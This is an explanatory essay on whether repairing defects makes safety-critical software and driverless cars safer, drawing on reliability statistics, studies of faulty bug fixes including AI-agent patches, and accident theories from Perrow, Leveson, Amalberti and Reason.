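Installing a fix for a rare defect can leave a single customer worse off. Someone who runs the software continuously for ten years has a 0.2% chance of meeting a defect that appears once in 5,000 years of use. If the fix has more than a 0.2% chance of causing an equally serious problem, they are better off without it.

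The calculation is different for a manufacturer with 10,000 copies in continuous use, because the same defect will cause about two failures a year and 100 such defects will cause about 200. Waiting for the failure is also a poor policy when it could kill someone. Adams's advice shows that makers of safety-critical systems gain less from each repair of a rare defect, and that the repair has to be very reliable to be worth making. It does not show that they should ignore rare defects, because Adams was weighing the cost of operational problems.

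### How much testing can demonstrate

Butler and Finelli (1991) argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical amount of testing can establish the failure rate required of the most critical systems. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, so it runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. Testers should expect to wait 1.1 million years to see one failure if they run a single copy, or 114 years if they run 10,000 copies at once. One failure is also too few to distinguish this system reliably from one that is ten times worse. Testers would want about three failures for that, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

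Repairing the system during the tests does not help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, described in *Software reliability* (1982), which measured how often programs failed after each correction. One program failed on 98% of its inputs at first and on fewer than one in 1,000 after five corrections. On the fitted trend, each further repair would divide its failure rate by about four, so the next defect would take about four times as long to appear.

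At that pace, the program would need 17 repairs to reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, even if it handled only one input a minute. Finding the last of those defects would take 42 years with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal use. For the other five programs in the experiment, it would take between 19 and 66 years. These estimates extrapolate far beyond a handful of corrections, but the trend would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the tests to be practical.

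Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. An observer who believes after 1,000 hours of testing that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure must have more or less believed it from the start, because the test adds very little evidence.

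Neither paper claims that such reliability is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention the telephone switches of the American Bell system, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of lost service a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that tests alone could not have justified confidence in that reliability beforehand. One alternative is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need software this reliable. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

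### Koopman on "fly-fix-fly"

Developers of driverless cars have often relied on driving the car, fixing whatever goes wrong and driving again, a cycle that aerospace engineers call "fly-fix-fly". In *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, an extract from a 2019 paper he wrote with Kane and Black, Koopman argues that this cycle cannot by itself show that a car is safe. He accepts that it can improve safety, especially when careful engineering has already made the system nearly perfect and the fixes do not change its design much.

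His main statistical objection is that failures on the road probably have a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare kinds of failure are so numerous that together they make up a large part of the risk. Suppose engineers have fixed all the common problems, but the car still handles 10,000 unusual situations dangerously, each arising once in 100 million miles. The car then has a dangerous failure every 10,000 miles on average. It will have about 100 failures in the next million miles, and correcting every one perfectly would lower the failure rate by about 1%.

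Bishop and Bloomfield's theory has the same implication. They note in their 1996 paper that if a program had infinitely many infinitely small defects, repair would never change its failure rate. With 10,000 defects, the N/(et) limit eventually falls, but in this example it stays above the car's actual starting failure rate until the fleet has driven 37 million miles.

Koopman also objects to developers dismissing failures whose causes they have since corrected, because then no number of failures could count against the car. To justify dismissing them, he says, a company would have to show that it had correctly diagnosed and fixed essentially all of them, which is especially hard when the fix is to retrain a learned model. It would also have to show that the fixes had added no new defects. Like Littlewood, he thinks that proving all this by driving alone means restarting the mileage count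 after every fix.

Koopman's account of the tail is a judgement about what engineers should expect, and his article gives no measurements of it. It seems plausible, because varied road conditions can cause rare failures even in software with no rarely used branches. But how much repair can achieve depends on how many situations cause such failures and how often each arises, and few developers could quantify either.

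### When a slow fall is good enough

A defender of repair can accept nearly all of this. In the four-defect example, the failure rate falls more and more slowly, but the program will have only four dangerous failures, however long people drive the cars. The first will probably come within a few hundred thousand miles and the last after about 100 million.

The N/(et) bound doesn't prove this on its own. If the failure rate stayed exactly at that bound, every tenfold increase in exposure would bring another 0.85N failures, and the total would grow for ever. A real set of defects cannot stay at the bound, because the defects that contribute most to the failure rate at time t are those with a rate of 1/t, and 1/t keeps falling while each defect's own rate stays fixed.

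How reassuring Bishop's lifetime ceiling is depends on N, the number of defects. Koopman's concern and Bishop's argument are both correct for the car with 10,000 rare defects. With perfect repair, it can have at most 10,000 further dangerous failures, or 100 accidents if a monitor stops 99 in every 100 failures. Most people would consider that a poor outcome for one product. With four defects and the same monitor, the expected total is 0.04 accidents.

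The argument for repair is much stronger when there is good reason to expect few defects, or none. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) consider a program that has a 90% chance of containing no dangerous defect and a 10% chance of containing one. The expected number of dangerous defects, N, is then 0.1, and the exposure needed to guarantee a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour falls from 3.7 billion hours to 37 million. The effect on long-term predictions is even larger. If the program has passed a test without failing, it has about a 90% chance of running for another 100 times the length of the test without a failure. An observer with no prior belief, using Littlewood and Strigini's rule, would put that chance at about 1%.

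### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian calculations normally require a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and an engineer asked to supply them all will end up inventing most of them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with a method called *conservative Bayesian inference*. Assessors state only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some goal. The method then uses whichever set of prior probabilities fits that statement and gives the least confidence after testing.

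Zhao and colleagues consider a company that wants 95% confidence that its driverless car is at least as safe as human drivers, measured by fatal events. American drivers had about 1.09 of these per 100 million miles in 2013. A well-known study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated that the car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality if mileage were the only evidence. If the company aimed to make the car 100 times safer than human drivers and was already 90% confident that it had succeeded, it would need only 69 million miles.

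If p is the fatality rate the company has to rule out and ε is the much lower rate it was aiming for, then in the worst case n miles without a fatality multiply the odds in the car's favour by about e^((p − ε)n). The saving arises because going from 90% confidence to 95% only requires the odds to roughly double, from 9:1 to 19:1. A company that starts with 10% confidence has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. That is much more than the RAND figure, so a weak prior belief does not reduce the driving needed.

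Even 69 million miles is a lot of test driving, so Lorenzo Strigini proposes asking only how likely a mishap is in the next stage of use in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, a talk on driverless cars. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that the design makes mishaps extremely rare, and one vehicle runs for a year without any. They can then be about 94% confident that the next five vehicle-years will also pass without a mishap. If they do, the company will have six mishap-free vehicle-years behind it and can run 30 more with the same confidence. Bishop and colleagues used this method, called confidence bootstrapping, to plan the growth of a fleet.

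Strigini does not claim that this guarantees a rate of 10⁻⁸ over the fleet's lifetime, and the manufacturer may still have to withdraw the vehicles if its initial confidence was badly mistaken.

### Where the prior confidence could come from

All of these savings depend on the confidence that assessors had before the vehicle went on the road, so that confidence needs better support than the developer's opinion. A good record with earlier products helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all n previous uses, and assessors know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. But success means that the earlier product had reached the extreme reliability required, and they found little evidence of this for most methods. The new product also has to resemble the old ones,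 and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

Mathematical proof could justify more confidence, but engineers can't yet prove that a neural network for interpreting street scenes is correctly designed. Zhao and colleagues therefore look to a separate safety subsystem that does a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, without machine learning. Engineers can check this subsystem by conventional methods, and if it is sound, it can support high confidence in the whole car even though the learned part has many defects.

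Strigini thinks a simple monitor of this kind might never miss a dangerous situation, but warns that this becomes less likely as its environment grows more complex. If the learned part keeps changing after release, the company also has to show that the changes don't make the monitor less effective. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Strigini (2025) says that strong claims are still hard to prove after years of refining these methods, and that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence was justified before it.

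Doubts about a change also limit how much assessors can learn from earlier driving. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a driverless vehicle that moves to new conditions, which its assessors have reason to think are easier. They start 80% confident that it meets its safety goal, and it handles 200 scenarios in the new conditions without failing. Those scenarios alone raise their confidence to 84%. Counting 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions as well raises it to 90%. Further evidence of the same kind adds less and less, because the assessors' initial doubts about the vehicle and the change limit how confident they can become.

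## The case that repairs bring new failures

Repairing a program with thousands of rare defects improves it slowly, as long as the repairs do no harm. But records from large software projects suggest that a substantial minority of repairs fail or break something else.

### How often fixes go wrong

Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined samples of post-release fixes to four operating systems: three open-source systems (Linux, FreeBSD and OpenSolaris) and a commercial one developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which arise when tasks running at the same time interfere with each other, the figure was 39%.

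Almost half of the incorrect fixes could cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems, according to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a programmer's blog post about the study by Yin and colleagues. The post mainly blames tight deadlines and a narrow focus. The developer concentrates on the reported problem and the testers on showing that it has gone, so nobody looks for effects elsewhere. Unfamiliarity with the code also plays a part. Yin and colleagues found that 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files involved.

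The headline percentages for "incorrect" fixes include those that left the old bug in place, added a new one, or did both. Capers Jones, whom the blog post quotes, estimates that about 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs.

Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, also looked only at new defects. They collected 1,579 regression bugs, which break something that used to work, from 57 versions of Linux, and traced the code changes that introduced or fixed them. Of 1,542 changes that fixed a regression, 60 (about 3.9%) introduced another. The true share is probably higher, because a new bug counted only if somebody had reported it as a regression and the records linked it to a particular change. For 451 of the bugs, Xiao and colleagues could identify either the change that introduced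 the bug or the one that fixed it, but not both.

One example began with a change meant to correct the way Linux set up a memory table for some Intel graphics chips. Afterwards, computers could crash when the graphics driver used table entries that did not exist. Developers restricted the driver to the valid entries, but their new code got the size of the table wrong on another chipset. The correction for that chipset introduced a third bug. A further change ended the sequence 290 days after the first bug report. Daniel Vetter, the driver's main developer, had written that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix".

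The evidence on fixes written by AI agents is less direct. Much of it comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents try to resolve real problem reports from Python projects and automatic tests check the results. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two studies of these patches. In one, researchers checked by hand 251 patches from an agent that used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and found that 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. In the other, which covered three systems, 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) examined 100 agent-written patches that had passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 handled the main case but missed unusual ones.

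These cases are mostly repairs that did not fully work, and they provide less evidence about new defects. According to *TDAD* (2026), benchmarks for coding agents mainly measure how many problems the agents solve and report damage to working code only incidentally, if at all. In one case in *SWE-Milestone* (2026), an agent put a check in the wrong function and broke three tests that had passed before.

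### New defects and the lifetime ceiling

Bishop's ceiling of N/p_fix failures assumes that repairs never add a defect elsewhere. He does not give a formula for the case where they do, but a simple one is easy to work out as an illustration. Suppose each failure and the response to it add b new dangerous defects on average. Each failure then removes p_fix defects and adds b, so the number of defects falls by p_fix − b. If the new defects behave like the old ones, the program will have

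expected lifetime failures = N / (p_fix − b).

For Bishop's flight equipment (N = 1, p_fix = 0.1 and p_acc = 0.001), in a fleet that stops after each failure, the totals are:

| New dangerous defects per failure (b) | Expected lifetime failures | Expected lifetime accidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 0.09 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 or more | no limit | no limit |

A small increase in b matters much more when b is already close to p_fix. Raising b from 0 to 0.05 doubles the number of accidents, and raising it from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies the number by five. When b reaches 0.1, repairs add defects as fast as they remove them.

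How close a real system comes to that point depends largely on what engineers do when they cannot explain a failure. In Bishop's example, they diagnose only one failure in ten. Suppose they leave the program alone after the other nine, and 24.4% of their changes are incorrect, which is the top of the range Yin and colleagues found. If each incorrect change either fails to remove the old defect or adds one new dangerous defect, the expected total rises from ten failures to 13. If every incorrect change does both, it rises to about 20. With the 39% rate that Yin and colleagues found for concurrency bugs, this worst case rises to about 45 failures. These totals are higher than Bishop's but still limited.

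Suppose the engineers now change something after every failure, hoping it will help. One change in ten still removes the real defect. If one change in ten also adds a dangerous defect, b is 0.1 and there is no longer a ceiling. A rate of bad changes that does little harm when engineers know the cause can therefore do serious harm when they are guessing.

Operating-system records are an imperfect guide to either case. Most bad fixes in an operating system endanger nobody, so the rate of new *dangerous* defects should be lower than these percentages. Teams that work on aircraft software also probably check their changes more carefully. But Yin and colleagues present their figures as minimums.

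The formula also assumes that the monitor is as effective against new defects as against old ones. In the hypothetical cars, the repair for the trailer defect made the program brake hard for overhead gantries. The short-range sensor can apply the brakes when the program fails to, but it cannot release them when the program brakes for no reason. For the flight equipment, suppose b is only 0.01, but one in ten failures from new defects causes an accident, instead of one in 1,000. There would be about 11 failures, only one of them from new defects, yet expected accidents would rise from 0.01 to 0.12, which is more than the table shows for b = 0.09.

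New defects can also invalidate the N/(et) limit on the failure rate. Pai points out that the limit doesn't hold if engineers eventually find more defects than they first estimated, and repairs that add defects make that more likely.

### Repairs that undo each other

Repairs can cancel each other out even when every change works as intended. For example, a hypothetical alarm system gives each object in its path a danger score and sounds an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Each time the system misses a hazard, engineers lower the threshold by an amount a. Each time it raises a false alarm, they raise the threshold by an amount b′.

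If misses are common, the threshold drifts down and false alarms become more frequent. If false alarms are common, it drifts up and misses become more frequent. On average it stops drifting where

a × P(miss) = b′ × P(false alarm),

with both probabilities measured per object encountered. Neither can settle at zero. If misses stopped, false alarms would keep pushing the threshold up until misses returned.

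Every failure moves the threshold, so it does not stay at the balance point. A few false alarms in a row leave it high, and the system misses more hazards than usual until a few misses lower it and the false alarms return. Someone who tracked only the misses would see each repair work for a while and then seem to stop working. Smaller adjustments would reduce these swings, but both error rates would still settle near the balance point.

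Suppose, for example, that hazards and harmless objects are equally common, that their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and that their average scores are two standard deviations apart. A better sensor might double that gap.

| Sensor | Adjustment after a miss, compared with a false alarm | Hazards missed | Harmless objects that set off the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | equal | 16% | 16% |
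| Original | four times as large | 7% | 29% |
| Better | equal | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Better | four times as large | 1.1% | 4.4% |

With the original sensor, reacting more strongly to misses reduces them but nearly doubles false alarms. Only the better sensor reduces both, because it gives the system more information to tell hazards from harmless objects.

Moving the threshold by the same amount after every complaint can have a worse result when harmless objects greatly outnumber hazards, as they do on most roads. If harmless objects are 100 times as common, equal adjustments with the original sensor lead to a threshold that misses about 68% of hazards. The engineers would hear about roughly as many misses as false alarms, so they might think the threshold was a fair balance.

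Engineers face the same trade-off in learned models. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) describes how fixing one kind of error can worsen another, and gives missed cases and false alarms as the common example. It notes that in medicine a missed case is usually more serious than a false alarm. Separately, retraining can cause a model to get unrelated cases wrong.

Driverless-car companies have also had to choose between these errors. According to Hackaday's *Fatalities vs False Positives* (2018), an article about Tesla and Uber crashes, Uber's laser sensors apparently triggered emergency braking too often, so the company switched automatic braking off and left emergencies to the human driver. Tesla responded to frequent false alarms from its radar by relying more on its cameras. The article adds that needless braking is dangerous because the car behind may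 not stop in time. Both companies reduced one error at the risk of another, but these examples do not show a failure rate that repeatedly rose and fell.

### Whether failure rates really go up and down

The claim that repairs can make a failure rate oscillate is still conjecture. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini raised the possibility in 2022 without any failure records to support it. Koopman makes a related point in *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, where he demands proof that fixes add no new defects, but he does not predict how the failure rate will change over many repairs.

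Repairs that introduce new faults do not by themselves make the failure rate oscillate. If every defect causes failures at the same rate and repairs add new defects at a steady rate, the expected failure rate stays flat when b equals p_fix and climbs when b is higher. When b is lower, the expected rate falls, but more slowly than it would if repairs added no defects. The expected rate goes up and down only if repairs work against each other, as in the threshold example, or if the quality of repairs or the way people use the system changes over time.

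The closest thing to relevant field evidence is *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in the software that runs an AI agent based on a large language model. These failures, which give no clear sign that anything is wrong, kept appearing at a roughly constant rate throughout the study despite repairs, and never twice in the same form. One fix made matters worse because a helper program meant to retry failed operations instead silently stopped 20 scripts partway through. Another corrected a real file-ownership problem unrelated to the error the developers were trying to remove. In another case, 67 checks verified nothing because they were running on empty text.

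This evidence comes from one system, and the steady flow of new failures could also come from many rare defects present from the start. The helper program shows that repairs caused some of the failures, but not that they caused enough to keep the rate flat.

Most reliability growth models rule out a rising failure rate by assumption. *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991) presents a general model that Miller developed with Ariela Sofer. The model rests on his earlier proof that if people use a program randomly and in an unchanging way, and engineers fix each fault immediately and perfectly, the expected failure rate is *completely monotone*. This means that the rate falls, the fall slows down, and all further derivatives continue to alternate in sign. A sum of terms like λe^(−λt), one for each defect, has this property.

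Almost any completely monotone curve could be the failure rate of some program, so Miller argues that engineers should not commit to one formula, such as the Jelinski-Moranda model. He and Sofer instead make a rough estimate from the observed failures and find the completely monotone curve closest to it. In simulated data, this often gave less biased estimates of the current failure rate than some widely used formulas did.

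However, the method can only fit a failure rate that falls or stays level. If a bad repair raised the rate halfway through a test, the fitted curve would smooth out the rise. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that repairs did no harm, and an engineer who suspects that repairs introduced new faults should examine the failures before and after each repair separately.

An uneven record also does not prove oscillation, because failure counts vary by chance. A program that averages four failures a month could easily have two one month and six the next. To show that the failure rate really rose and fell, researchers would need enough failures between repairs to rule out chance, as well as records of how much the system was used and of every change made to it. This data is hard to get for safety-critical systems, because a system that failed often enough to provide it would probably be taken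 out of service.

### How far checks can help

Defenders of repair reply that competent teams keep b small. Such teams run *regression tests*, which repeat cases that worked before the change. They release an update to a few users first and can restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, model software development as a series of barriers to estimate how well checks before release catch faults. Each stage of work creates faults, and each review or test catches a fraction of those that reach it. In a safety-critical project of about 1,500 lines, code and design reviews caught at most about 30% of faults. Testing caught at most 37% to 48%, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, caught at most 60% to 77%. Published figures from elsewhere in industry were mostly higher.

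If those limits applied to repairs, and each check missed faults independently of the others, at least 8% of new faults would get past all three. A team that introduced a fault in one out of five draft repairs would then release a fault in at least one in about 60 repairs. This reduction doesn't apply to Yin and colleagues' percentages, because the fixes in the operating-system studies had already been through whatever checks their developers used. A team would need better checks than those developers had to improve on those percentages.

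Regression tests also miss failures they don't cover. About 86% of the bugs in Xiao and colleagues' chains involved device drivers, power management or other code close to the hardware, where changes are hard to test on every machine that will run them. AI agents may also skip existing tests. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) points out that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, chooses which tests to run, so it may break working functions without detecting the failure. The paper proposes a tool that selects a small set of relevant old tests and runs them on the agent's patch. If an agent writes the tests as well as the patch, someone also has to check the tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) warns that a patch can pass all the available tests and still contain faults, and that tests need to accept correct patches as well as reject bad ones.

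*When Errors Become Narratives* recommends going beyond individual tests. After fixing a bug, the developers wrote a general rule against that kind of mistake, then a scanner to enforce it automatically. In their experience, rules alone were not enough, because people had to remember them.

Releasing an update in stages catches defects that cause frequent failures, but it can miss those that rarely do. Suppose the manufacturer of the hypothetical cars sends the trailer update to 1% of the fleet for a month. Those cars will drive about 8,300 miles. If the update makes the program fail every 1,000 miles on average, the manufacturer will almost certainly find out before the other cars receive it. But the gantry defect causes only two failures in 10 million miles, so the chance of seeing one during the trial is about 1 in 600. The update would almost certainly pass, and every car would get the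 new defect.

The Linux records suggest that some new defects stay hidden for a long time. Xiao and colleagues found that users often noticed the side effects of a fix quickly, but in 13 of the 100 chains, the last bug was discovered at least four major versions after the first.

Restoring the previous version removes the new defect but brings back the old one. In the lifetime formula, that counts as a failed fix, which lowers p_fix, instead of a new defect, which raises b. Engineers can only do this if they realise that the update caused the failure and still have a usable earlier version. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend treating every change that a self-modifying AI system keeps as a numbered repair, retesting the system, and monitoring how many failures follow.

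Bishop likewise lowers p_fix when a repair leaves a fault in the same piece of code. He suggests that even if a botched repair makes that code fail more often, it cannot fail more often than it runs. This approach fits the Intel graphics bugs quite well, since the developers were struggling with closely related code throughout. The gantry defect is in the same rule as the trailer defect, so Bishop could count the two as one defect that engineers have not yet fixed. But the failure has changed from braking too little to braking too much. The short-range sensor offers no protection against braking too much, so the manufacturer would need a new estimate of p_acc.

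## The case that accidents do not come from removable defects

The gantry defect in the hypothetical cars is in a rule that engineers can find and rewrite. Suppose a later model has an accident even though every part works as specified. When its braking program detects an obstacle, it slows the car to 5 km/h and leaves the final stop to the short-range sensor. The sensor ignores obstacles below 8 km/h so that drivers can park close to walls. The car slows for a trailer, as intended, and then rolls into a man unloading it.

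Engineers could prevent a repeat by changing either speed. But the car may contain many similar mismatches, and the correction doesn't change whatever let two teams choose incompatible speeds. Perrow writes mainly about how parts combine in unexpected ways, and Leveson about why nobody catches those combinations in time.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow's *normal accident theory* is about systems with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means trouble in one part spreads fast, with little slack for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for an absent teacher, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple.

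In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow argues that systems with both properties will eventually have *system accidents*, in which small failures interact unexpectedly and defeat the safeguards. He calls these accidents "normal" because the design makes them inescapable, even if they are rare.

His main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which he attributes to four failures. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by responding as they had been trained to. Over half of the reactor core melted. Three of the four failures had happened before, so engineers had been warned about each of those three, but not about the combination.

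Perrow also doubts that investigators can tell which conditions mattered. If they find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody checks the plants that had both and ran safely. An unnoticed condition C may also have been necessary, or enough on its own. Repair can still work when investigators miss C. If the accident needed A, removing A prevents a repeat. The repair fails only if C can cause the accident without A.

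He is harsher about the response after two American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying United Nations peacekeeping officials. He calls the hundreds of remedial steps that followed "largely irrelevant", since only one of more than 1,000 sorties had gone wrong. Because the event was so rare, it would take about 3,000 more sorties without a shooting to provide decent evidence that the steps had helped, though its rarity does not prove that they were irrelevant.

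Safety devices can contribute to accidents. The fourth failure at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, added to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which introduced the theory, Perrow argues that precautions add complexity and may therefore create new kinds of accident.

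### Pairs and triples

A simple count shows when this argument is strong. A system with 20 components has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, or 1,330 combinations in total. Suppose that some of these combinations are harmful, that each harmful one is equally likely to cause the next accident, and that a repair removes exactly one harmful combination.

| Harmful combinations out of 1,330 | Share of the risk that one repair removes | New harmful combinations if the repair adds a component |
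| --- | --- | --- |
| 133 | 0.75% | 21 |
| 13 | 8% | 2 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.3 |

The last column shows the result if the engineers make the repair by adding a component. A 21st component forms 20 new pairs and 190 new groups of three, which are assumed to be harmful as often as the old combinations. If the system has 13 harmful combinations before the repair, the engineers remove one and add two. The number of harmful combinations stays the same when about one combination in 210 is harmful.

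A device that protects against many combinations is much more worthwhile. If the new component stops nine out of ten accidents from the 13 original combinations but none from the two it creates, the risk still falls by about three-quarters. Perrow's objection therefore applies best to a device added to prevent a repeat of one particular accident.

We cannot tell from the count which row describes a real plant. Perrow gives reasons to expect harmful combinations in nuclear plants and few on assembly lines, but he does not measure how common they are. He also says that system accidents are far less common than component failure accidents, which he considers preventable.

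### Leveson's control view

Perrow concentrates on accidents that start with failures. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that parts can also interact dangerously when none of them has failed, as in the car with mismatched speeds. But they think Perrow is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, meaning backup parts. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, install interlocks that block dangerous actions, or remove unnecessary complexity. They don't have to foresee every cause of an accident to prepare for one. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats even though nobody can list every way it might sink.

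Separating parts can help a great deal. If engineers divide the 20 components into four groups of five that don't interact, only 40 pairs and 40 triples remain of the original 1,330. Real systems need some links between groups, but air traffic control works roughly this way. It divides the sky into sectors, limits how controllers hand aircraft from one to another, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct mistakes. Perrow uses the same example and recommends redesigning some dangerous systems this way, so he and Leveson are closer than her criticism suggests, although he would abandon some other systems altogether.

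Leveson treats safety as a control problem. *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay on her book of the same name, explains that a controller needs information about what it controls, an understanding of that information, and ways to decide and act. A controller can be a device, a manager or a regulator, and each level sets limits for the one below. An accident means these controls were inadequate, often at several levels, so the essay rejects the idea of a single root cause.

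In the car with mismatched speeds, the sensor team did not know that the braking program relied on the sensor below 8 km/h, and nobody was responsible for checking that the car could detect obstacles at every speed. Lowering the sensor's limit to 4 km/h would prevent this accident, but it would not give teams the information they lacked, so another mismatch, perhaps between braking and steering, could reach customers in the same way.

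Leveson's real cases include the space shuttle. Leveson (2020) says in *Safety III* that she helped write the accident report on Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing. Dulac and colleagues say that NASA had known about falling foam for two decades and that every attempt to fix it had failed. The shuttle had just over 4,000 components in the categories where a failure could destroy it, and at any time more than 3,000 waivers let it fly with problems engineers had not completely resolved. Before the accident, NASA gave shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a space-station launch.

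In their view, the Columbia and Challenger disasters both arose from uncertainty in the engineering and in how people made decisions about it. After Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA redesigned the booster joint that had failed. The repair was necessary, but it could not change how managers would weigh a different unresolved problem against the launch schedule.

Leveson's argument supports deeper repairs, which are harder to check. Engineers can test a new speed limit in an afternoon, but it might take many years to find out whether a new reporting line between two teams prevents accidents.

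### Amalberti on very safe systems

René Amalberti, a French physician who worked on flight safety, argues in *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001) that the usual methods of improving safety stop working once a system has about one catastrophic accident in 10 million operations. In a less safe system, accidents resemble earlier incidents, so correcting the causes of those incidents prevents accidents. In a very safe system, engineers have already made most of these corrections. The remaining accidents come from combinations of minor events, none of which seems serious enough on its own to warn of a disaster. Adding a rule after every incident may reduce safety, because people have more rules to reconcile and less freedom to adapt to the unexpected.

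Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, examined Norwegian railways in light of Amalberti's argument. The accident rate fell by more than 80% between 1962 and 2011. Staff reported 2,722 incidents in 2002 and 15,995 in 2011, without a matching rise in accidents. The extra reports could mean more hazards, more alert staff, or a greater willingness to report, and Elvik and Voll could not tell which. Trains passed stop signals nearly 700 times a year, often because the signal was faulty and the track was clear. None of the thousands of such events since 2000 had led to a collision.

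This supports Amalberti's claim that incidents become poor guides to accidents. The records do not show that improvement had stopped, and they could hardly have done so because fatal accidents were so rare. Elvik and Voll's model implies a fatal train accident about once every six years. At that rate, the chance of a decade without one is 18%, and halving the risk would raise that chance only to 43%.

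Norwegian railways also provide an example of a rule that can both prevent and contribute to accidents. In 2010 an operator at an Oslo shunting yard released a track brake by mistake, and a set of empty container wagons rolled down to the harbour. A rule about applying parking brakes would have prevented this, but nobody at the yard, which had gone nearly 40 years without a serious accident, knew of it. In 1993 a driver forgot to release his parking brake before setting off. He stopped when he noticed smoke, got out and released the brake, and the locomotive rolled away and hit a local train, killing several people. These accidents show why a new rule needs as much checking as new code, although two cases do not show that adding rules usually makes railways less safe.

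Some drivers had also begun to rely on the automatic brakes to stop the train. A good monitor stops more failures from becoming accidents, but it may lead people to take less care and so cause more failures.

### Reason's cycle of fear and forgetting

The shunting yard fits a pattern that the psychologist James Reason describes in *In Search of Safety*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution* (2008). After a loss or a frightening near miss, managers spend money on safety, and the organisation becomes more resistant to accidents. After a quiet period, managers "forget to be afraid" and move resources back to production, which makes the organisation vulnerable again. Luck makes these changes hard to see, because a vulnerable organisation can avoid disaster for years and a careful one can still have a bad accident.

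Reason (1998) argues in *Achieving a safe culture* that layers of protection make it easier to forget the danger. The layers make accidents rare, but they also make the system harder to understand and distance its operators from the hazards. People may then leave known gaps open. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office's dealings, but they kept turning to work that seemed more urgent.

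Bishop's formula treats p_fix, the chance that a defect is fixed each time it causes a failure, as constant. But if Reason is right, p_fix falls when an organisation relaxes. If it fell from one in two to one in ten, a defect would cause ten failures on average instead of two.

Reason recommends regular checks, without waiting for an incident, and "global reforms rather than local repairs". For the mismatched car, a global reform would mean reviewing every case in which one part depends on another. He says that models like his can be useful without being literally true. The cycle he describes is plausible, but he does not estimate how quickly organisations relax, so a manufacturer cannot use it to decide how often to review its defences.

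### High-reliability organisations

From the late 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including American air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They attributed these records to agreement that safety is important, learning from near misses, backup people and equipment, and a culture that guides staff who have to act on their own. Weick called safety a "dynamic non-event", in which nothing seems to happen, but only because people keep making adjustments. Reason (2000) wrote in *Human error* that such organisations are constantly preoccupied with the possibility of failure.

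These findings challenge Perrow's view of management. He argues that tight coupling requires central control, because events move too fast for discussion, while complexity requires local control, because only the people on the spot can understand what is happening. He doubts that an organisation can have both. High-reliability researchers reply that it can if staff share priorities. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a survey by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, discusses culture as a way to combine the two.

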